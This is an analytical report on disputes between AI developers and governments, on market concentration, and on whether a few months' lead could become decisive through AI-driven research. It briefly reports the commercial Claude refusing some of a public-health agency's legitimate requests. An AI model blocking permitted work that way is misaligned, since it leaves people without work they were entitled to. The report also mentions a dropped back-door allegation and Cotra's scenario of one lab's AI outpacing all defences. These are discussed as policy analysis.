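The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a proper chance to respond, and had exceeded its authority under the first statute. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into models already in use. The judge also cited a message the Pentagon sent after announcing the ban, telling Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

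On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, since that gave the company a way to influence the software. The statute did not require malice. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because negotiations failed, not because of anything Anthropic had said in public. This is hard to reconcile with the California court's findings.

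The government needed only one win, and while the appeals ruling stands, many contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

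The Pentagon did not get the unrestricted Claude it first asked for, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic had much more at stake. It gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could turn to other vendors at once, but it could not stop using Claude immediately, and it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. The designation did not cripple Anthropic, whose spending on compute kept rising.

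### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The US government's main way to put pressure on Chinese AI developers is to restrict their supply of chips. Export controls stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence applies to the chips, the rule seems to avoid the question, raised in the Fable dispute, of whether remote access is itself an export.

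Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If the forecast is right, an American regulator can slow a leading Chinese laboratory considerably without stopping it. But the rule is barely two weeks old, and Moonshot may keep some access, because some data centres may obtain licences and others may break the rule.

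American policy on chips has also been unstable. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden administration rule that would have limited chip exports to a much broader group of countries. The withdrawal came days before the rule was due to take effect, as the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported. Governments that were planning data centres around the limit had to start again, and they had little say in either decision.

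### What companies can refuse, ration and buy

A developer's refusal achieves little if a competitor will accept the same terms. Safeguards built into the product are harder to get around. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic had built the safeguards for the general public, not to obstruct the agency, and it worked with the government to fix the problem. The version for national security users has no safeguard that can block a request, and Anthropic cannot read the risk scores that its monitoring system records. Anthropic therefore has very little control over the product used by the customer with the most bargaining power.

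Developers can also decide who gets a strong model first. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use Mythos for defensive work. Partners can repair their software before attackers have a comparable tool, while a small bank outside the programme has to wait. Since June, however, Anthropic has shared this choice with the government. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed the release of Mythos 5 only to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners when the controls ended. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly approve early access for one political party's committee before an election and refuse it to the other's. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such a decision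 because the framework is unpublished.

Companies can also spend money on elections. In the November 2026 midterms, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favoured stricter safety rules did well, according to Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The results are weak evidence about the effect of the industry's money, because many of the losing candidates would have lost anyway in a landslide, and Transformer judged that AI decided few races. Still, the spending did not secure a friendly Congress. Any strong new law also needs Trump's signature, which may matter more, because a company might be able to protect itself by persuading him alone.

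Governments also depend on the companies' knowledge. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the laboratories building the newest models hold most of the understanding of them. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In the Fable dispute, one company found the problem and another repaired it. Government researchers tested the repair, and Anthropic then promised staff and significant compute for future government testing. An inspector who relies on a company's staff and computers can still find faults, but will probably find fewer of those the company has missed or does not want to discuss.

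PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed the government for its lack of experts and called its approvals "almost vibes-based". The lack of experts did not stop the government from issuing the June order, but may have made it cruder, since the order took the models away from every user in the world over one reported weakness.

### Countries without their own compute

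Foreign customers were not involved in the dispute between Anthropic and Washington, but they lost access to Fable 5 along with American customers. Few countries had a comparable model of their own to use instead. According to Segal, in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, the computing power of large groups of AI chips working together. China had 15%, and all other countries combined had the remaining 10%. (Epoch AI's much lower figure for China counts chips by owner.) In 2024, American developers produced 40 notable models, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three.

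Companies could use this dependence themselves. Segal suggests that they might cut a weaker state off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content moderation, but cites no case of this happening. The damage would depend on how much the state's tax office, hospitals or schools relied on the model and how fast they could switch to another.

The European Union wants more compute on its own territory. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November that Europe plans seven large AI computing centres for about €30 billion, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*. She estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion. The seven centres would cost less than a tenth of what the five American hyperscalers were expected to spend in 2026 alone. They would probably also run on American-designed chips,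 which would leave them exposed to US government decisions, but Europe has some leverage through ASML's lithography machines.

Poorer countries can't afford such centres and have no company like ASML. Segal doubts that AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own chips, data centres and models, is realistic even for middle powers such as India and South Korea, let alone for developing economies. Competition between suppliers helps them more. Chinese models are close to the frontier and cheaper than American ones, and War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable interruption of American access pushes foreign companies and governments towards them. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, as long as it has chips to run it on. If it instead uses a Chinese model on Chinese servers, it depends on China rather than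 the United States.

### Who can overrule whom

The letter of 12 June comes closest to what Weber called imperative control. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic a specific command, and the company complied within hours. No company exercised comparable control over the US government in these disputes. It is less certain that the executive can compel a company to work for it. Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms but then excluded the company instead, so nobody knows whether the Defense Production Act would have let him force it to, or how willingly Anthropic's engineers would have worked under such an order.

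American courts can overrule the executive, but a company may have to wait for a favorable ruling. Anthropic could still win, but the designation that the appeals court upheld has been in force since March. Chinese companies have less room to resist. Segal writes that their interests do not always match the state's, but there is little question that the Communist Party is in command.

These few cases support only modest conclusions. Two of the three main disputes involved the same company and the same administration, which were already feuding when the second dispute began. Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike had motivated the June order. A different president might not have acted against Fable 5, and a company on better terms with the White House might have resolved the dispute by phone.

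Open disputes are also an unrepresentative sample of dealings between governments and AI companies. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, there was no order to challenge, and the public learned of the request because OpenAI disclosed it. The public record understates the government's power if many companies comply without disclosing it, but could overstate that power if officials avoid making demands they expect a company to refuse.

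Nobody tried the most drastic moves either. No developer defied an order, copied its weights to another country or withdrew its models from a government without warning, and no government seized a data centre. The Pentagon could also do without Anthropic because several other companies sold models of similar quality. If Claude had been far better than the rest, a threat to buy elsewhere would have put little pressure on Anthropic, and Hegseth would have had much more reason to compel the company to cooperate.

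## Why does AI development favour the largest firms, and what works against it?

Costs will largely determine whether customers such as the Pentagon can still choose between several similar models in a few years. A frontier model costs about as much to develop for a thousand customers as for a billion, which favours companies that already have many customers. But competitors can copy much of what a leader has paid to discover.

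### The cost of a model and the cost of using it

A developer pays for research, data and training before it sells anything. Economists call these fixed costs, because they don't depend on sales. Each use of the finished model then costs a bit more in chips and electricity. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of one use and q the number of uses sold, then

average cost = F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost, F, is $10 billion and the cost per use, c, is $1. A firm that sells 10 billion uses pays an average of $2 per use, and a firm that sells 1 billion pays $11. At a price of $3 per use, the larger firm makes a profit of $10 billion and the smaller one loses $8 billion, even if their models are equally good.

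The same reasoning shows how many firms a market can support. If equal firms share total demand Q at price p, they can all recover their fixed costs only if there are at most (p − c)Q/F of them. With a price of $3 and demand of 20 billion uses, the market can support four firms. If the fixed cost quadruples while demand only doubles, it can support two.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. A single model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer can spread its fixed cost over many industries. A revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), added that the cost of competing at the frontier was rising so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer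 and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra did not know whether it or the cost would grow faster.

The advantage of size also depends on c, the cost of each use. If each use cost $20 instead of $1, the two firms' average costs would be $21 and $30, a proportionally much smaller difference. Models that work on a task for hours use a lot of compute, so c is no longer negligible for the most valuable work. Fixed costs are still very large, though. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments.

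### From revenue to compute to better models

A company with more revenue can rent more chips, use them to develop better models, and attract more customers with those models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) calls this a cumulative advantage. The accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, show how recently its revenue became large enough to pay for its compute.

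In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). Investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026, revenue was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, while compute cost $8.95 billion, about four times as much (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Compute spending fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

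The least reliable step in the argument that AI development favours the largest firms is the one from more compute to better models. Compute may be necessary at the frontier, but a company can waste a great deal of it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of model capability, and GPT-5 scored 150. Google owns more AI chips than anyone else, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at writing software with agents.

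### Data from users

People who use a model generate data that its developer can train on, and a better model then attracts more users. A similar loop helped search engines and social networks dominate their markets. Korinek and Vipra consider the loop weaker for AI models, because conversations with users are not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can gain more from new data than the leader if each extra batch adds less than the last. A ChatGPT subscription also doesn't become much more useful when other people subscribe, unlike a social network, which depends on other people joining.

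Customers' habits may protect the leading firms more than data does. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied how business customers used models through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Over time, more firms had tried several models, but most did the bulk of their work with one. Marciniak adds that a customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one cloud company faces real costs if it moves to another.

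### Ownership across chips, cloud and models

Google designs chips, rents out computing power, develops models and puts them into its own search engine and office software. An independent developer may have to pay another company's profit margin at each of these steps. Avoiding those margins can lower prices for customers, as Korinek and Vipra acknowledge, but a company that owns several steps can also deny competitors something they need or charge them more for it.

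They were particularly worried that Microsoft could "strangle" OpenAI, because it was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and had begun to develop competing models. OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, when close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to the company, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. But OpenAI has since also signed contracts with Google and Amazon, and Microsoft built its Copilot Cowork product on Anthropic's models (*The Inference Bottleneck*, 2026). So far the large suppliers have preferred to earn money from several developers at once, which makes it harder for any one supplier to cut a developer off.

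### Capital

Developers have to reserve chips and data centres years ahead, before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's contracts for compute and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch describe in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. It had $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June and raised about $81 billion more in November by selling shares to the public, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Few newcomers could persuade a supplier to sign similar contracts.

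Those contracts are a danger to Anthropic too. It can cancel its lease with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, but under other contracts it must pay whether or not it uses the compute. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers could leave at any time. Large fixed commitments favour a big company while its sales are growing, but could ruin it if that growth stops.

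Rich outsiders can still enter the market. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 was among the three best publicly available models. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders, which gives some protection against monopoly but limits competition to the very rich.

### Two developers with most of the world's compute?

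Epoch AI illustrated how far the advantage of the leaders might go. OpenAI and Anthropic together used somewhat under 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose that they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their stock then grows by a third more than the total each year, and after t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t.

The formula gives about 40% after two and a half years and a little over 80% after five. A few months later it gives more than 100%, which is impossible.

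Epoch AI calls the illustration naive and warns that its growth rates come from too short a record to establish a stable trend. OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to obtain chips that other companies already use, many under long contracts. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that demand from the two developers was the main cause. The remaining chips may become more expensive as the two take more of the market.

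Developers that already use most of the world's compute can't keep growing faster than the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, even as chips improve. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Otherwise, the leading developers' growth must slow within a few years, possibly after they have come to dominate the supply. If two competitors held 80% of the world's compute, neither would have a monopoly, but everyone else would have very little for training.

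### Copying the leaders

A developer can catch up through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves it much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer paid for.

Epoch AI examined how much compute developers can save through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used its R1 model to train several versions of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 in this way. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, so the model being trained cannot be arbitrarily small. Only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) were needed to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

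In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce such a disadvantage several times over but probably not eliminate it. Distilled models tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work, and a developer still needs its own large-scale training by trial and error to produce a model that reasons well. The leaders can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which prevents competitors from querying and distilling them.

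Ideas also spread without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories developed reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But the largest companies read everyone else's papers and can outbid others for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that this exchange of people and ideas helps smaller laboratories much more than larger ones.

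### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models spread capability further, because any company with enough chips can run them and sell access. To measure how far they lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index that adjusts for their difficulty. It then finds how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 the previous November, which puts Kimi at least five months behind. The margin of error for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so any single comparison is rough.

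Open-weight models lagged behind closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months in October 2025. The lag is longer in cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for earlier models.

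A different method makes open-weight developers look faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long these developers took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They needed eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and about five to six months to match the first closed models that worked reliably as agents. By then, however, the closed developers had advanced further, which explains how the time needed to match a given model could fall while the lag behind the latest one grew slightly.

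Both methods may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the lag is almost twice what the public tests show. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. Comparing release dates also leaves out the time a closed developer has a finished model to itself, which the same analysts put at up to 114 days for Fable 5.

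The supply of open-weight models depends on companies that may stop releasing them. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had entered the market late and earned its money from advertising, so giving them away cost it little. It has since moved towards closed models, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same.

### Falling prices and close rivals

In a later version of the Demirer study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of a given level of capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Yet open-weight models' share of the use measured in the first version stayed below 30%, according to a passage quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Many customers evidently pay for something that capability scores miss, or want the best model available. Nathan Lambert, of the newsletter Interconnects,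 argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in "perpetual catch-up". The open-weight share may have risen in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues report that by August Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the daily volume OpenAI had sold to software developers in late March.

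The leading companies also put pressure on each other. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Fable was ahead on software engineering (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). Two months later another tester, Artificial Analysis, ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and the new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Since agents became reliable, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average. A customer who dislikes one company's price or terms can get something nearly as good from the other.

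### The monopoly prediction against the market of 2026

When Vipra and Korinek published their argument in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the two economists described the competition as fierce. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 for language-model services. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, but the four largest firms together still held 81%. The study classes the market as moderately concentrated, apparently by an older standard, but 2,086 is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

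The prediction of a single winner has therefore failed so far. Vipra and Korinek had also allowed for a small number of leaders, with intense competition among the models behind them, which describes 2026 quite well. Demand seems to have grown fast enough to support several developers despite the rising fixed cost. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill, and copying kept it less expensive to follow the leaders than to lead.

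Fierce competition is only weak evidence that the market will stay competitive, however. If rivals cut prices until they barely cover the cost of each use, as Korinek and Vipra thought they were doing in 2024, nobody recovers the fixed cost. Many digital platforms went through years of such losses before one or two survivors began to make large profits. Some AI developers have already dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had been developing its own models, and paid $650 million to license its technology. OpenAI is still competing, but it made an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025.

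Anthropic's profitable quarter suggests that at least one leading firm can now charge enough to cover its costs, but its revenue cannot keep growing fourteenfold a year. Covering those costs will be harder if demand slows while the cost of the next model keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra also noted that a laboratory with better models can use them to speed up its own research, an advantage that earlier platforms did not have. If this effect became strong enough, the leader could improve faster than its competitors could copy it.

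## Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

When AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, the developer with the best model also has the best researchers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. In an intelligence explosion they might still be a few months apart, but they would make far more progress in those months.

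If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of m months is ahead by a factor of

2^(m/d).

A developer with a three-month lead has a model 1.19 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. Capability has no natural unit, so here it means the amount of research a model can do on a fixed number of chips. A model that does eight times as much research isn't necessarily eight times as intelligent, and its owner isn't eight times as powerful.

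Cotra thinks there is a good chance that if one developer is a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers, it would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Police forces, armies and software companies increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. If the leader's systems were the only ones good enough for this, we might, in Cotra's words, have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leader could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Cotra calls this second outcome plausible, and stresses that both depend on how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

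### Why AI research might speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare the growth of human and AI research effort. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of a given ability grow 25-fold each year.

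Such growth matters little while AI contributes only a small part of all research. But suppose people and AI systems each contribute 100 units in some year. At these rates, that year's total is about double the previous year's. The next year, people contribute 104 units and AI systems 2,500, so the total grows thirteenfold.

Compute cannot keep growing at this rate for very long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs. A feedback loop in software alone would be more worrying for the balance between developers. AI systems would find better training methods, which would produce better AI systems without more chips. Such a loop could also die out. The Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, presumably saved time for the researchers designing the next one, but it did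 not start an explosion in photocopier technology because each improvement sped up the next by a trivial amount.

### The simplest model

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort that has gone into it so far, starting from 1. Suppose that

A = E^r,

where r measures how well research pays. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, they supply effort at the rate A, so

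dE/dt = E^r.

When accumulated effort doubles, the software becomes 2^r times as good. The next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last one, but the AI researchers now work 2^r times as fast, so it takes 2/2^r times as long. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. At r = 0.5 each takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. At r = 2 each takes half as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes three and the one after that six weeks, and the sum of all of them is only a year. The exact solution for any r other than 1 is

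E = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1) if r is above 1. No real quantity does that, so the model must break down somewhere before then.

The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two developers are identical except that one starts three months after the other. With time measured in years, the quality of the leader's software divided by the follower's is:

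| Months since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| 9 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 4 |
| 11 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 16 |

If r is below 1, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks, although the follower never makes up the three months. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the advantage stays constant however fast that growth is, so a developer that is eight times ahead stays eight times ahead. The advantage keeps growing only if r is above 1.

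Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because the model assumes it from the start and progress still slows if r is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, makes this distinction by using the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for progress that AI systems can speed up without any growth in human labour or training compute. The paper also considers the possibility that only some narrow capabilities would accelerate.

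### Estimates of r

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that r is usually estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a developer can reach the same performance with less training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software where doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance, which implies that r is above 1. They give an AI-driven software loop a roughly even chance of accelerating.

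The estimates are weak because nobody has measured algorithmic efficiency well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that most evidence suggests the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which draws on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

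Suppose, for illustration, that research inputs grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use, then r = ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2. If efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6, r is about 0.5, and if it grows by a factor of 10, r is 2.5. Published estimates of efficiency growth alone therefore vary enough to produce any of the three columns in the table.

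Another source of error, according to Davidson, is that some training methods help very little in small models and a great deal in large ones. When a developer discovers such a method and uses it to train a much larger model, part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute, which would not be available in an explosion on a fixed number of chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model appears to show a threefold gain in efficiency over its 2025 methods, but the gain would have been 2.5 times with the amount of compute used in 2025. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, too often for the error to be large, and thinks it is probably not a serious obstacle to an explosion. But under the same assumption about inputs, the correction in the example lowers r from 1.2 to exactly 1, so even a small error matters if the true value is near the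 threshold.

### Scarce compute and harder ideas

A new training method is of little use until somebody has tested it, and testing requires chips. Laboratories already use most of their compute for experiments, so if they suddenly had a million AI researchers, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting for compute.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily production can replace labour with capital. Here the capital is compute. Let L be research labour and K compute, both equal to 1 today. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, research output is

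2LK/(L + K).

With the same compute, ten times as much labour raises output by a factor of 1.82, and unlimited labour only doubles it. If the elasticity is above 1, output has no such ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers could easily replace compute. In the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, the two were complements, so adding more of one helped little without more of the other. Ten years of data from four companies is hardly enough to determine which version is right.

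The usual reply is that good researchers need fewer experiments. AI systems could choose tests more carefully, run them on small models and write code that gets more out of each chip. Testing on small models is less promising because, as Davidson points out, it could miss a method that only helps in large ones. If compute does turn out to be the bottleneck, the developer with the most chips gains more than the one with the best ideas. This would probably keep today's leading developers close together as long as none of them has far more compute than the others.

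Ideas may also get harder to find. The model already allows for this, because r is below 1 when rising difficulty outweighs the gain from better researchers, but it assumes that r never changes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI research to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that shows whether an improvement grows or dies away from one generation of AI systems to the next. It finds that rising difficulty can end a period of growth. If r were 2 for three doublings of effort and then fell well below 1, software would become 64 times as good before progress slowed. The leader would gain a lot before the follower began to close the gap.

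### Leaks, followers and limits

AI companies find it hard to keep secrets because their staff change jobs and competitors can query and copy their products. If a follower can learn of any discovery and put it to use within six weeks, its lag can't stay above six weeks. If capability also doubles every month, a six-week lag makes the leader at most about 2.8 times as capable as the follower, compared with 8 times for a three-month lag.

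A leader could protect its lead better than today's developers do. It could keep its best model to itself, and its researchers would be AIs, which would not leave for other companies. Anthropic already withholds some information. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed evidence from an outside assessment partly because publication "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Secrecy would not help much if someone stole the model's weights, because the thief would immediately have the same AI researchers, though not the leader's chips.

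Leaks can also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality* finds that when organisations share improvements, the field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. An intelligence explosion of that kind would be fast but wouldn't give anyone much of a lead.

Followers would have intelligence explosions of their own. In the simple model, the follower reaches each level exactly three months after the leader, so even an enormous lead is temporary if the leader only continues its research. To keep its lead, it could try to buy up the chips its competitors need, sabotage their work or win a government's protection.

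Physical limits would eventually stop both. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these limits are distant. By their very rough estimate, language models needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain needs, and the best possible software is probably far more efficient than the brain. A factor of 100,000 is about 17 doublings, or nearly a year and a half of progress at one doubling a month. That would leave plenty of time for a large gap to open, but the follower would reach the limit three months after the leader, and any advantage in software would then disappear.

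### The evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sent staff to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

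The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

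Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be overestimating, and METR (2026) had urged caution in July about similar surveys with answers of around two and four times. They could also be right about their own tasks. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times as much labour raises research output by a factor of 1.85, so their estimate is compatible with a doubling of progress if compute is a severe bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its assessment several times, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the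 evidence METR considered most informative.

Earlier models' results on research tests were less impressive. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people would have achieved about 4% for the same money. Newer models may do considerably better. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

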